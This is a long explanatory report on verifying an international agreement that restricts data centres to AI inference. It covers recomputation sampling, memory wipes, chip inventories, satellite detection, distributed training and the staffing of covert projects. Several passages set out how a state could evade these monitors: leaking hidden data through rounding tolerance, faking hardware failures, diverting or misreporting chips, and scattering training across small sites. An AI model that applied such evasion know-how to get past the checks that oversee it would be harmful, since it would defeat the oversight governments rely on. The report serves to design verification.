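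The MIRI design would do this in a sealed room inside the data centre, on at least three independent sets of computers. The operator trusts one set, the verifier trusts another, and a third party supplies the last. The fast chips that rerun the request don't receive the operator's recorded answer, so they can't just repeat it. A result leaves the room only if all the sets produce the same one, and normally it contains little more than confirmation that the sample passed.

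The sample can be small. If a share p of the requests breaks the rule and every check is accurate, the chance that n random checks catch at least one violation is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Three hundred clean checks therefore give 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of requests broke the rule. Three thousand lower the limit to 0.1%, and about thirty thousand lower it to 0.01%. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the size of the data centre. In the design's example, a fleet of 200,000 chips answers 17 billion requests a day, so thirty thousand checks would cover about one request in 570,000.

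The operator has to bring its model into the sealed room, which a government may refuse to allow for its best systems. In a reply to a reader, Clymer called this a big downside and pointed to research on splitting a model into a small private part and a large part that is useless without it. An operator could instead use a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof to show that an answer came from a particular model without revealing the weights, but these proofs are slow. One published system took 803 seconds on a single chip to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights, and frontier models are far larger.

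According to the MIRI design, random sampling could make even this practical. In the same fleet of 200,000 chips, 100 chips dedicated to these proofs could complete about 11,000 a day. If none failed in a day, inspectors could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of requests had broken the rule. For a model a hundred times larger, each proof would take an estimated ten times as long. The proofs also use whole-number arithmetic, which doesn't reproduce the exact rounding of AI chips, and the design lists this as an unsolved problem.

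Rounding also complicates ordinary recomputation. Honest reruns sometimes differ slightly from the original, so the verifier has to tolerate some mismatch, which could in principle carry hidden data. Clymer puts the tolerance in current prototypes at about 1% of output. Cankaya and colleagues cite a better 2025 result, for an open model with 30 billion weights, in which less than 0.5% of the output's capacity could carry hidden data. That is about a tenth of a bit per token, but across 200,000 chips running at full capacity it adds up to 40 megabits a second, enough to move a terabyte in under three days. They regard this as by far the largest remaining leak in their system.

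Recomputation also can't detect distillation, because answers generated for a hidden student model would match the approved model like any others.

### Memory wipes

If some data might still get past the taps, the verifier can have the operator periodically erase each rack's memory to limit how much forbidden work it accumulates. But it is hard to prove that the memory was erased.

The verifier can check for a hidden model by having the rack fill its memory with other data. The verifier sends a short random number, which the rack expands through a long chain of calculations into enough data to fill all its storage. The verifier then asks for the contents of randomly chosen locations and allows about a millisecond for each reply, which is long enough to look up a stored value but too short to recalculate it. Correct replies within that time show that the data fills the storage, leaving no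 room for a hidden model. The operator then reloads the approved model through a fast channel that accepts only registered weights.

*Memory Wipes* reports the first trials by Amodo Design, an engineering firm that works on AI verification. The firm began with a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer with 2 gigabytes of memory. Its program overwrote more than 1,900 megabytes of that memory and all of an attached drive. The firm then measured how fast a server with Nvidia H200 chips could produce the filler. The server's main processor did about 40,900 calculations per millisecond, so the firm arranged the chain to require at least 65,536 calculations to recover any missing value. From these speeds it estimated that one tray of a GB200, a newer Nvidia system built from many such trays, would take 43 minutes to wipe, not counting its disks. The firm had first published shorter times,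 but corrected them after finding that it had left out part of the security requirement.

Disks were much slower. The firm filled a one-terabyte drive with an advertised speed of 4,000 megabytes a second. The drive slowed sharply after the first 12 gigabytes, averaged about 160 megabytes a second, and took an hour and 35 minutes to fill. At that rate, 15 terabytes of disk would take more than 24 hours, which is where the figure of about 24 hours for wiping a rack comes from. The firm did not wipe a rack, and it thinks writing to several drives in parallel might shorten the time.

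Estimates of how much memory would survive a wipe differ enormously. Amodo Design expects to get this below one gigabyte by using a stripped-down operating system. A figure of more than 100 terabytes per rack is a reader's interpretation of the firm's inventory of a GB200's memory, not a measurement, and apparently counts reserve capacity inside the drives that ordinary commands can't reach. Clymer calculates that a verifier must account for all but about 0.005% of a rack's memory to rule out a hidden model of one gigabyte. Wipes could roughly meet that standard if the firm is right, but would be useless against a hidden model if the larger figure is right. Keeping the disks outside the racks would avoid both the delay and most of the dispute, and the firm is now considering data centres built that way.

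A successful wipe proves that the rack held almost nothing else at that moment, but it doesn't show what the rack did before or will do after. All the connected machines must also be wiped at the same time, including network switches, which have their own memory. Otherwise, data could survive in one machine while the verifier checked another.

### Checking that declared work fills the machines

The last method looks for spare capacity. The verifier reruns a sample of the declared requests and measures how much computing time and memory they need. It scales this up to all the declared requests and compares the total with the site's capacity. If declared inference accounts for 97% of that capacity, at most 3% is left for anything else.

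Unlike the taps, this method catches forbidden work even if the results never leave the building. Its accuracy depends on the verifier's estimates of how much computing each request used and how much the hardware can deliver. Permitted inference also leaves much arithmetic capacity idle, because chips generating text spend much of their time waiting for weights to arrive from memory, and because demand falls at night. An operator might have to switch off idle machines or fill them with dummy work. Memory is probably easier to account for than arithmetic, since an approved model takes up the same space whether or not anyone is using it. Clymer thinks the method is probably practical but has "lots of snags", and he knew of no robust demonstration.

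### How strict the checks must be

Clymer sets a threshold for each of three methods and argues that meeting any one threshold would probably make training impractical with current techniques. The table compares the thresholds with the test results so far.

| Threshold | Results so far |
|---|---|
| Declared work accounts for over 95% of computation or memory | No robust demonstration |
| Memory wipes every few minutes | An estimated 43 minutes for one tray without disks |
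| Unexplained output below 0.01% | About 0.5% to 1% in prototypes |

The 95% figure comes from a guess about undeclared chips. He supposes that a state might keep about 5% of its capacity outside the declared sites, so diverting less than another 5% from inside them would gain it little. If a search found nearly all the chips, the threshold would need to be stricter. With the bandwidth cap in place, wipes every few minutes would keep even a small model from loading, since 3 gigabytes would take over eight hours to enter a rack at 100 kilobytes a second. Under the output threshold, a rack with the same cap could send only 10 bytes a second that the verifier couldn't explain.

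Frequent wipes seem the least likely of the three to work. If a wipe took 43 minutes, wiping a tray once a day would take up 3% of its working time, which an operator might accept, but wiping it every few minutes would leave no time for inference. Clymer also says wipes may be impractical. The best prototype for recomputation leaks about fifty times too much, but there is a clear way to improve it.

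When he first wrote the essay, Clymer thought none of these measures was obviously feasible at short notice. After talking to more people, he added a note that they could be developed quickly and that some would probably reach the prototype stage within months. He singled out recomputation and memory accounting as probably workable.

He also guessed that developers would need at least a year to find training methods that got around these limits, if such methods exist, but that AI systems able to do research by themselves might find them sooner. The thresholds depend on how training works today, so a verifier would have to revise them as methods changed. The taps leave a permanent record, which would help because an inspector with better software could re-examine the previous year's traffic. A cheat would therefore have to evade future methods of analysis as well as current ones.

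### False alarms and reproducible inference

One objection to recomputation is that if honest reruns sometimes fail to match, inspectors will keep finding apparent violations at honest sites. If they made 30,000 checks a day and one honest check in 10,000 failed, an innocent operator would have to explain about three mismatches a day. The agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated each mismatch as cheating, but a verifier that got used to excusing them could miss a real violation.

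Most of the mismatches arise because computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. A server handling thirty requests at once may add in a different order from one handling three, and occasionally the difference changes which word the model chooses. An inspector who knows the conditions of the original run can reproduce the error exactly. The MIRI design requires the operator to record the type of chip, the exact weights, the way the work was divided among chips, the software versions, and the number of requests handled together. Only the number of requests changes from moment to moment.

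Cankaya, who wrote the MIRI design and led the Oxford paper, and the American company Thinking Machines Lab found separately in 2025 that inference already gives bit-for-bit identical results if the conditions stay fixed. DeepSeek, one of China's leading developers, has since released software that makes a large commercial model reproducible however many requests it handles at once, supposedly with little loss of speed. Cankaya and colleagues take this as evidence that reproducibility can work at full scale as well as in the laboratory. If it can, recomputation could leave almost no unexplained output, well within Clymer's threshold.

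This will be harder across a whole fleet than for one model. Every software library involved has to behave predictably, and an update to any of them can break the match. An operator would need to freeze its software between agreed updates and test again after each one. That is extra work, but the rule already requires a register of approved models, which could also list approved software.

Machines will also break down, which could cut answers short, and a cheat could fake some of these failures. Cankaya and colleagues use failure rates that Meta reported for one of its training runs to estimate about 96 hardware failures a day among 200,000 chips. Even if every failure were a deliberate signal, together they would carry only about a thousand bits a day. A verifier can therefore tolerate failures at the normal rate and investigate only if the rate rises.

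So false alarms don't seem to make the method unworkable, but the two governments would still need an agreed way to resolve the few that remained. Under the MIRI design, trials would first show which faults are typical. When an alarm occurred, the operator would then disclose more and more, in a fixed series of steps, until both sides could tell an error from a violation. The design doesn't specify those steps, partly because they are a political question.

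### How soon could a system be in place?

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its Scientific Advisory Board, gives the most optimistic official view. It lists the division of computing between training and inference among the things that are possible to verify "today or in the near future". That is fair if the operator cooperates but too optimistic if the operator is hostile, since nobody has yet shown a complete system that would withstand a state's efforts to defeat it.

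Engineers give more detailed estimates. Clymer thinks that with a year's notice, inspectors could securely remove the high-speed cables and cap bandwidth, and could probably get recomputation working, though perhaps with more leakage than his threshold allows. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration model of their gateway to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The MIRI design requires equipment that inspectors could install in existing data centres within weeks or months, preferably for less than 1% of the cost of the monitored hardware. These are targets for designers rather than forecasts, and several parts don't exist yet, including a version of the traffic-cleaning device built from simple, fixed circuits.

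Chips that certify their own work would be more convenient. Some AI chips already have a secure enclave, a sealed-off area that can certify which program is running inside it. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern inference, rates this approach as near-term and estimates that companies could comply within two to three years if a regulator required it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which also considers treaties, says that enclaves on AI chips still need research before governments could rely on them. The assessments differ partly because trust in the chipmaker depends on who is inspecting. An American regulator might accept Nvidia's word that an enclave is sound, but Beijing would have to trust an American company not to help the American government. For an agreement between the two countries, taps and recomputation are the better bet, even though they need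 more equipment and guards.

These estimates suggest that crude limits on declared sites could be in place about a year after a decision, and a fuller system in one to two years, which is also what Plan A assumes. All of them come from people who want such systems to exist, some of whom would build them. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* lists "only being used for inference and not training" among the claims that the field wants to make provable, and describes building blocks and pilots rather than a finished product. Hostile testing could lengthen the schedule, since a state could practise attacks in secret on its own copy of the equipment. The equipment could not physically stop a government from expelling the inspectors and taking over a site, though the other side would know at once.

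The timetable also depends on research that has to start before there is a treaty. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya argues that doing this research in advance could be decisive if leaders came to fear AI and had little time to act. He writes that interest is growing but that the problem still gets too little attention.

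## Could a state hide enough chips and power for a separate project?

A state could probably hide several hundred thousand H100-equivalents if it started before an agreement took effect. Hiding several million would be much harder, and so would adding to a hidden stock once inspectors were watching the chip factories. To detect hidden chips, the verifier has to work out how many chips the state owns, count the ones it can see, and explain the difference. Network taps and memory wipes at declared sites don't help with this.

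### Counting the chips

Counting advanced AI chips starts at the factories, because very few can make them. *Introducing Plan A* lists TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China. Under Plan A, both governments would send auditors to the factories, which could sell only to licensed customers. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares this with American rules on addictive medicines, which require factories and pharmacies to register and accept inspections. Chip buyers would also need permission to resell. Some of these rules already exist. According to the same essay, in January 2026 the Trump administration began requiring chipmakers to check the identity of their customers, and of their customers' customers, as part of a plan to sell certain chips to China.

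Chips already in use are harder to count. Scher and colleagues would have owners report them, and would then compare the reports with several years of sales records from manufacturers and distributors. They expect that even classified government programmes probably bought their chips through channels that left a trace. The comparison is a subtraction:

missing chips = chips delivered − chips declared − chips confirmed as scrapped

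Suppose sales records list 2.5 million H100-equivalents as having reached a country. Inspectors count 2.3 million at declared sites and confirm that owners have scrapped 75,000. The missing 125,000, or 5% of the total, could be in a hidden data centre, or the records could be slightly wrong. If 125,000 chips had never been recorded, the country could hide them and inspectors would find no gap.

A commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement of its scenario wrote that most AI chips probably break after about five years of use. If so, a hidden stock would shrink unless the state could replenish it. But a state could also report working chips as broken, so inspectors would need to see the broken chips. These inspections would matter more each year as more chips were scrapped.

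Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, has already tried such a count from public sources. It traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026). It also looked for the buildings that house the chips, mainly the largest and most visible ones, and found those holding 15% of the total. Governments could do much better because they can demand private sales records. They would still have to get from 22% of chips without a known owner to the 1.5% expected to be missed under Plan A.

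The verifier also needs to know that chips stay where it counted them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes two ways to check. Inspectors could immediately begin visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure that none leave. Alternatively, each chip could answer messages from servers in known places and sign its replies with a secret key stored inside it. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within four milliseconds would prove that the chip was no more than 600 kilometres from the server.

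Checking chips' locations remotely would spare the owner an inspection, but the checks aren't precise enough to distinguish a declared data centre from a warehouse in the next town. Anyone who extracted a chip's key could also fake its replies. Existing chips would need an extra processor to support these checks, so counting chips and using cameras are the better choice for a first inventory.

### Why track chips instead of searching for buildings?

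Scher and Thiergart would monitor both chips and data centres but rely more on the chips. A secret data centre may be hard to find, while every advanced chip comes from a narrow supply chain that governments can watch. Developers are also getting better at training one model across several data centres, so inspectors who found every very large building could still miss a project that used many smaller ones.

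A search for hidden chips can also finish, whereas a search for buildings would have to continue because a state can always put up another. *How to Catch a GPU* points out that if no new chips can escape the monitored supply chain, the verifier has to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement begins, because a hidden stock can only shrink after that.

It would also miss chips that nobody has switched on. Verifiers face the same difficulty with stored nuclear weapons. The US National Academies' *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) explains that a weapon's radiation is easy to shield, and that instruments can detect it only within about 100 metres even without shielding. The National Academies judged that information from somebody who knew about a hidden store was the surest way to find it. A crate of chips gives off no radiation. But unlike a warhead,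 a chip is useless in storage, so a hidden project must eventually power its chips and get rid of their heat.

### What satellites and power lines reveal

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a large data centre needs a lot of cooling equipment, usually outdoors or on the roof. This equipment is the main way to tell a data centre from other buildings in satellite images. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. Scher and colleagues would also look at the power grid. Aluminium smelters and desalination plants use about as much power as large data centres, and their transmission lines are visible even in publicly available images.

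A government could put its chips inside an existing industrial site with a large grid connection, such as a smelter, and the power lines would look the same as before. Analysts would then have to notice new cooling equipment or a drop in the plant's normal production. An underground hall would hide the racks, but it would still have to release their heat.

Satellites are of little use for finding small clusters. The MIRI draft would require states to declare any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, and a 10-megawatt site holds several hundred times as many. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that the search for hidden capacity becomes intractable as the threshold falls. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI warned that the many American data centres under 100 megawatts could together hold significant computing capacity, and that even a perfect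 analysis of a building may not show who uses the computers inside.

Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) uses open sources to map AI data centres in China. This would give inspectors a starting list, but secret military sites are the least likely to appear on it. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing that don't depend on another country's cooperation.

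Equipment suppliers' records could fill some of the gaps. A large data centre needs transformers, chillers and usually backup generators, and a manufacturer's order book might show a big delivery to an address with no declared site. But much of this equipment in a Chinese project would come from Chinese companies, so an American verifier would need access to their books as well. Records of chipmaking equipment would probably be more useful, because few companies make the most advanced machines and the number installed in a factory limits how many chips it can produce.

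### How much could China hide?

In a supplement to Plan A on covert projects, AI Futures Project supposes that China starts diverting chips a year before an agreement. It estimates that by the time the agreement began, China could have secured between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity without Washington getting unambiguous evidence. The group gives this range an 80% chance of containing the true figure. Its median estimate is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for later discovery. In one branch of the scenario, the hidden project has about 500,000.

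The estimate assumes that China runs the diversion competently and that the United States carries out Plan A's policies competently. If the United States neglected its chip records, it would lose track of more chips, and if China started earlier, it could probably divert more. The estimate also depends on the word "unambiguous", because Washington might have good reasons for suspicion and still lack proof, so 1.5 million is not the number of chips China could hide without anybody noticing.

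The absolute numbers depend on how fast the world builds chips. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, roughly ten times the recent stock, so the median is about 0.75% of the total. The same share of the recent stock, about 20 million, would be only 150,000. The forecasters say that team members had different intuitions about covert projects, that they remain substantially uncertain, and that more work could significantly improve the analysis.

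Clymer's guess of 5% is a share of the state's own capacity, while the Plan A figure is a share of the world's. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's share at about an eighth of the world total, including capacity it uses remotely through the cloud. Five per cent of an eighth is about 0.6% of the world's capacity, close to the Plan A median. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because Clymer offers his figure as an example rather than a calculation.

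The United States has far more AI computing capacity than China, so if each hid 5% of its capacity, the American project would have several times as many chips. China would also find it harder than the United States to trace hidden chips, because Nvidia, which keeps the sales records, is an American company.

To support his guess, Clymer writes that intelligence agencies have counted concealed assets such as tanks and warheads with a median error of 15%, meaning half the counts were off by more. A 15% error on 2.5 million H100-equivalents is 375,000, three times the size of a 5% diversion. A verifier whose only evidence was that inaccurate couldn't tell whether the diversion had happened. Clymer expects chips to be easier to count than missiles, but still thinks it would be hard to know whether China had diverted 5%.

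The 15% figure is hard to assess because Clymer doesn't say which counts it covers or how the errors were measured. CIA's *Accuracy of Intel Estimates* explains that estimates are hard to score because nobody ever learns the truth about many of them, and others turn out partly right and partly wrong. If analysts predict 500 missiles and the true number is 510, most people would call the estimate correct, but it isn't obvious how large the error would have to be before they called it wrong.

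American estimates of China's nuclear arsenal are hard to verify because China doesn't publish a warhead count. When outsiders speculated that China had hundreds or thousands more warheads than commonly assumed, the commander of US nuclear forces publicly rejected this and put the arsenal at several hundred. The Federation of American Scientists' *DIA Estimates For Chinese Nuclear Warheads* finds that a much later official estimate, in the "low couple of hundreds", roughly matched what officials had said nearly a decade before. That consistency doesn't show the estimates were accurate, so Clymer's figure is better treated as a rough warning about counting errors than as a measured error rate for hidden chips.

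### How much power would the hidden chips need?

An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and its share of the rest of the server, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts. The table applies that per-chip figure to the Plan A estimates. Newer chips need less power for the same work, so the fourth column assumes they need half as much.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Share of 200 million | Power with H100s | Power if newer chips need half | Number of 10-megawatt sites with H100s |
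|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.1% | 0.28 gigawatts | 0.14 gigawatts | 28 |
| 500,000 | 0.25% | 0.7 gigawatts | 0.35 gigawatts | 70 |
| 1.5 million | 0.75% | 2.1 gigawatts | 1.05 gigawatts | 210 |
| 2.8 million | 1.4% | 3.9 gigawatts | 2 gigawatts | 392 |

According to Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking, the largest AI data centre in operation is Colossus 2, at about 0.95 gigawatts. A single site with 500,000 H100s would need about three-quarters as much power, and one with 1.5 million would need more than twice as much. Even with chips that used half the power, the larger site would still need more than Colossus 2. Satellite images would almost certainly show a new building of that size, but analysts might not know what it was for if it stood inside a large industrial complex.

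A state using Chinese chips would probably have to hide more of them. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, DeepSeek researchers found that Huawei's Ascend 910C performs about 60% as well as an H100. A stock of 1.5 million H100-equivalents would therefore take 2.5 million of these chips. If each drew as much power as an H100, they would need 3.5 gigawatts.

A load of 2.1 gigawatts wouldn't show up in national electricity statistics. China uses more than 1,000 gigawatts on average, so the load would be about 0.2% of that and hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in demand. Detection would depend on substations, power lines and metering records near particular sites.

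To stay below the satellite threshold, a state would have to divide its chips among many buildings. For 1.5 million H100s, it would need about 210 sites of 10 megawatts. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above that size in 2023, counting only those that owners or others had labelled as data centres. Two hundred more would be a very large construction programme, although a government could put some of them in existing buildings.

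### Smuggled and home-made chips

Smugglers have already moved chips on a scale that would be a concern under Plan A. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, in breach of American export controls. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total capacity. Indictments and investigative reporting document nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. If the median is right, more than half of the smuggled capacity hasn't been publicly reported.

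The median is also about 3.3% of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, more than twice the upper end of the Plan A range. The Plan A estimate could still be right, because it covers one year of diversion under much stricter controls. Inspectors might also learn of the smuggled chips, since Chinese companies may run many of them in ordinary commercial data centres, which Beijing could declare like any others.

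The bigger problem is that smuggling makes the inventory uncertain. Epoch AI's high and low estimates of smuggled computing power differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, about half of China's total capacity on ChinaTalk's figures. A verifier starting today could not detect a missing 5% just by subtracting declared chips from the estimated total. Beijing may not know where all the smuggled chips are either, since their buyers had reasons to keep quiet. An agreement might have to offer amnesty to owners who declare their chips.

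Chips made in China are in principle the easiest to divert because they leave no foreign sales record, but there are far fewer of them. The Institute for Progress estimates that, if no chips were exported or smuggled to China, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI computing capacity produced in 2026 as China. At that ratio, if the United States obtained ten million H100-equivalents in a year, China would get roughly 200,000 to 480,000. A Chinese project that wanted 1.5 million would need several years of that output or would have to use foreign chips, which leave sales records abroad.

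A Chinese factory could hide working chips from on-site inspectors by reporting them as defective. Some of the chips on every silicon wafer don't work, and the factory discards them. If half of the chips worked but the factory reported 45%, a tenth of the working chips would be missing from its records. Inspectors would need to test samples of the rejects and confirm that the factory destroyed the rest.

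A foreign factory can count the dies it makes (the pieces of silicon at the centre of chips), but that count does not prove that they went to permitted users. In 2024, analysts found dies made by TSMC inside Huawei's Ascend chips, although American rules barred TSMC from supplying Huawei. A state could also stockpile dies and memory before an agreement and have a factory assemble them into chips later. An inventory of finished chips would miss that capacity, so inspectors would have to count the main components as well.

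### Training across many small sites

A hidden project with 210 sites would be useful for training only if the sites could work together on one model. Until recently, this seemed impractical because chips exchange huge amounts of data during training. In February 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described a new method from Google DeepMind that needed about a hundred times less bandwidth. Clark (2025) noted that much AI policy assumes governments can control development by monitoring large data centres, and that distributed training breaks this assumption.

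These methods let each site train its own copy of the model for a while before combining its changes with those from other sites. Clymer cites Google results in which groups of chips combined their changes about 2,000 times less often with little loss of quality. If a training step took ten seconds and the sites combined a terabyte of changes every 2,000 steps, they would exchange data about every five and a half hours. A link of 100 gigabits a second would carry the terabyte in 80 seconds, less than half a per cent of that time. Clymer thinks developers could also compress the changes about a hundredfold.

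A government with its own fibre network could probably supply such links. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* describes a Chinese network that connects data centres in 40 cities across about 2,000 kilometres and went into operation in December 2025. Chinese media claim that the connected centres are 98% as efficient as a single one. Introl, which sells data-centre services, says this would be remarkable if confirmed. The 98% figure is too uncertain to rely on, but the network shows that China has the physical connections.

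Nobody has publicly shown that decentralised training works for a frontier model. According to Astral Codex Ten, the largest successful decentralised run reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used specialised AI chips in different places. That record probably understates what a state could do, since companies that can build large data centres openly have little reason to scatter their chips. A state cheating on an agreement would have a reason, so Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors may need to monitor sites with as few as 5,000 chips.

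Ordinary phones and laptops are a much smaller worry. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers, more than any government could enlist in secret. Plan A would reconsider if production of consumer devices seemed likely to about double, which Astral Codex Ten expects in the mid-2030s at present growth rates.

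Splitting a project among small sites makes each one harder to find, but gives the verifier more chances to find one. If every site had an independent 1% chance of discovery each year, the verifier would have about a 50% chance of finding at least one of 70 sites within a year, and an 88% chance with 210 sites. The true chances wouldn't be independent, because a good disguise would probably hide many sites at once, while one builder or operator who talked might expose several. A verifier that found a single building with 7,000 undeclared chips would have evidence of a violation, but might not know whether it had caught a careless company or one part of a national project.

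## How many people would a secret training project need?

A hidden training project might need between about 120 and 7,700 people, depending mainly on how many sites it used and how much of the research it could leave to AI systems. In the larger versions, most of the staff would be technicians, guards and builders, whom either government could easily recruit. Between 50 and 1,200 would be specialists in AI development, and only a few dozen of those would be very hard to replace. These figures leave out the workers who make the chips and the officials who know about the project but don't work on it.

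### Who does what

A small group of research leads decides which methods to try, how to divide the chips between experiments and the main run, and when to abandon an approach. Few people have had the chance to learn how to make these decisions. Developers report that many ideas work in small experiments but fail in large ones (Scher, 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*). Only large experiments show which ideas will work at scale, and few companies have enough chips to run many of them.

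Training engineers write the software that splits the work across the chips, and they keep a training run going when equipment breaks. At the failure rate that Cankaya and colleagues took from Meta's figures, a project with 500,000 chips would have about 240 hardware failures a day. Engineers at large cloud companies have many of the necessary skills, but far fewer engineers have managed a run on tens of thousands of chips.

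Data and evaluation staff collect and clean text, write tasks and scoring procedures for reinforcement learning, and test the model as it develops. A good software engineer could probably learn most of this within months. Data-centre operators, builders and guards don't need to know anything about AI.

*AI Sovereignty* (2026), an analysis of AI as an instrument of national power, describes the people who train frontier models as a small part of a very large workforce. Most of the others serve the models to users, maintain data centres and fit AI into businesses and government. A hidden project has no customers, so it could do without much of that workforce.

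| Role | Skill required | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Research leads | Experience of directing very large runs | Probably a few hundred people worldwide |
| Training engineers | Experience with clusters of thousands of chips | Thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, worldwide |
| Data and evaluation staff | Programming or subject knowledge | Many of the world's software engineers, after some training |
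| Data-centre operators | Electrical, cooling and server maintenance | Far more people than needed in both countries |
| Builders | Ordinary construction trades | Far more people than needed in both countries |
| Guards and security officers | Vetting and ordinary security training | Far more people than needed in both countries |

Estimates of the number of specialists vary widely because they count different groups. Scher gives a range from thousands, for the technical staff of frontier companies, to tens of millions, for all software engineers and AI chip company employees. He considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall figure. In 2025 Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000 and the group critical to frontier development in the hundreds. They also cite a figure of fewer than 150 from David Luan, a former OpenAI executive. By comparison,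 about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Scher and Thiergart wrote of "hundreds to thousands" of experts, including those who design and make chips. All of these authors have worked at MIRI, so the estimates aren't independent.

The estimates cover the whole world, but most of these people presumably work in the United States or China. China must have at least several hundred training specialists, since DeepSeek alone has employed more than 200 and has several domestic competitors.

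### How large are the known teams?

Published author lists give a rough idea of how many people it takes to develop a frontier model. Google's report on Gemini 1.5 lists 1,135 contributors (cited by Scher and colleagues). DeepSeek's five main technical papers, including those on V3 and R1, have 223 authors between them, according to Zegart and Johnston's *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base*.

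Author lists are an imperfect measure of staffing. A long list may include people who contributed for only a few weeks, and most lists leave out the technicians who run the buildings. Google's model also handled images, audio and video, which a secret project could omit. DeepSeek's smaller number is therefore probably the better guide to what it would need, although DeepSeek could draw on years of research published by others. A secret project would have much less new research to draw on if the agreement restricted it.

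DeepSeek's staff were experienced. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025), Zegart and Johnston traced the careers of the company's researchers since its founding in 2023. They identified a "key team" of 31 top contributors, who averaged more than 1,500 citations each. About thirty experienced people seem to be enough to lead an effort of this size, though the rest of the team mattered too.

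The study also bears on whether China could staff a project without foreign help. Of the 201 researchers whose earlier careers could be confidently identified, 171 belonged to Chinese universities or related research institutes and only 15 to American ones, the Hoover Institution reports. More than half of the researchers had never left China to study or work, according to Stanford HAI's *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI Talent Base*, and nearly all had studied or trained in China. Only 24% had any ties to the United States, and Johnston and Zegart found that 63% of those had spent just one year there.

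The minority with American experience may still matter more than its size suggests. In a later update, *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*, Johnston and Zegart counted 80 researchers with some American affiliation and found them the most accomplished group in the pool, with an average of 4,108 citations. Most of them now work in China. If Beijing wanted its strongest researchers on a secret project, American colleagues would already know many of them.

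### Who would be hard to replace?

Research leads are the scarcest group. *AI Sovereignty* reports that companies have offered the most sought-after people pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and sometimes billions. A project that took thirty leads from a worldwide group of 300 would use a tenth of the supply, and colleagues and competitors would notice if several leads stopped appearing in public.

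Experienced training engineers are easier to replace. A team of 130 would be less than 3% of the 5,000 technical staff at the top companies, and a government could recruit some of the team from cloud providers, universities and its own laboratories. The project might lose a few months while these recruits learned. An inference-only rule would make recruitment easier, because many training specialists would lose their old work.

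The rule might also make some of them unwilling to take part. Scher guesses that if governments made the forbidden research a crime, effort on frontier AI would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. The estimate applies more to companies and independent researchers than to a hidden state project, because a government could promise its staff immunity or order them to take part.

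### How many people would the sites need?

Keeping one person on duty at all hours takes about five employees, because a week has 168 hours and people take holidays and fall ill. If a 10-megawatt site always had two technicians and one guard on duty, it would need 15 staff. A project with 500,000 H100s spread over 70 such sites would need 1,050. If the same chips were at a single site with 20 people on duty, the project would need about 100.

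Scattering the chips therefore adds roughly 950 people, any of whom might reveal the project. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) similarly think that, in the extreme case of a state training a model on thousands of ordinary consumer devices, the network would probably involve many accomplices.

New sites also need builders. If a crew of 60 can turn an existing building into a 10-megawatt data centre in six months, and the state has two years to prepare, each crew could convert four buildings. The state would then need 15 builders per site, or 1,050 for 70 sites. With only one year, it would need twice as many.

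Most of these workers wouldn't need to know what the chips were for. A technician can replace broken servers without knowing what they compute, and an electrician may believe the building belongs to a bank or a military command. But these workers could still expose the site.

### Could AI systems replace the researchers?

The approved models can already write code, launch experiments and analyse the results, so a state that broke the rule could use them to train new ones with fewer researchers. Companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their research is done by AI systems, but most measure activity, and few show how many fewer people a company would need.

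Anthropic announced in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the company uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without any human involvement. "Leads" corresponds to AL4, where the AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. Over 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none reached AL5.

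Anthropic calculated the index from its own internal records, including Slack messages, so outsiders can't easily check it. The index also doesn't show that the company could dismiss 26% of its researchers, because people still have to choose the tasks, supervise the AI and check its work. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 AI agents (programs in which a model carries out a task over many steps) were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, though nobody has suggested that they did the work of 30,000 people.

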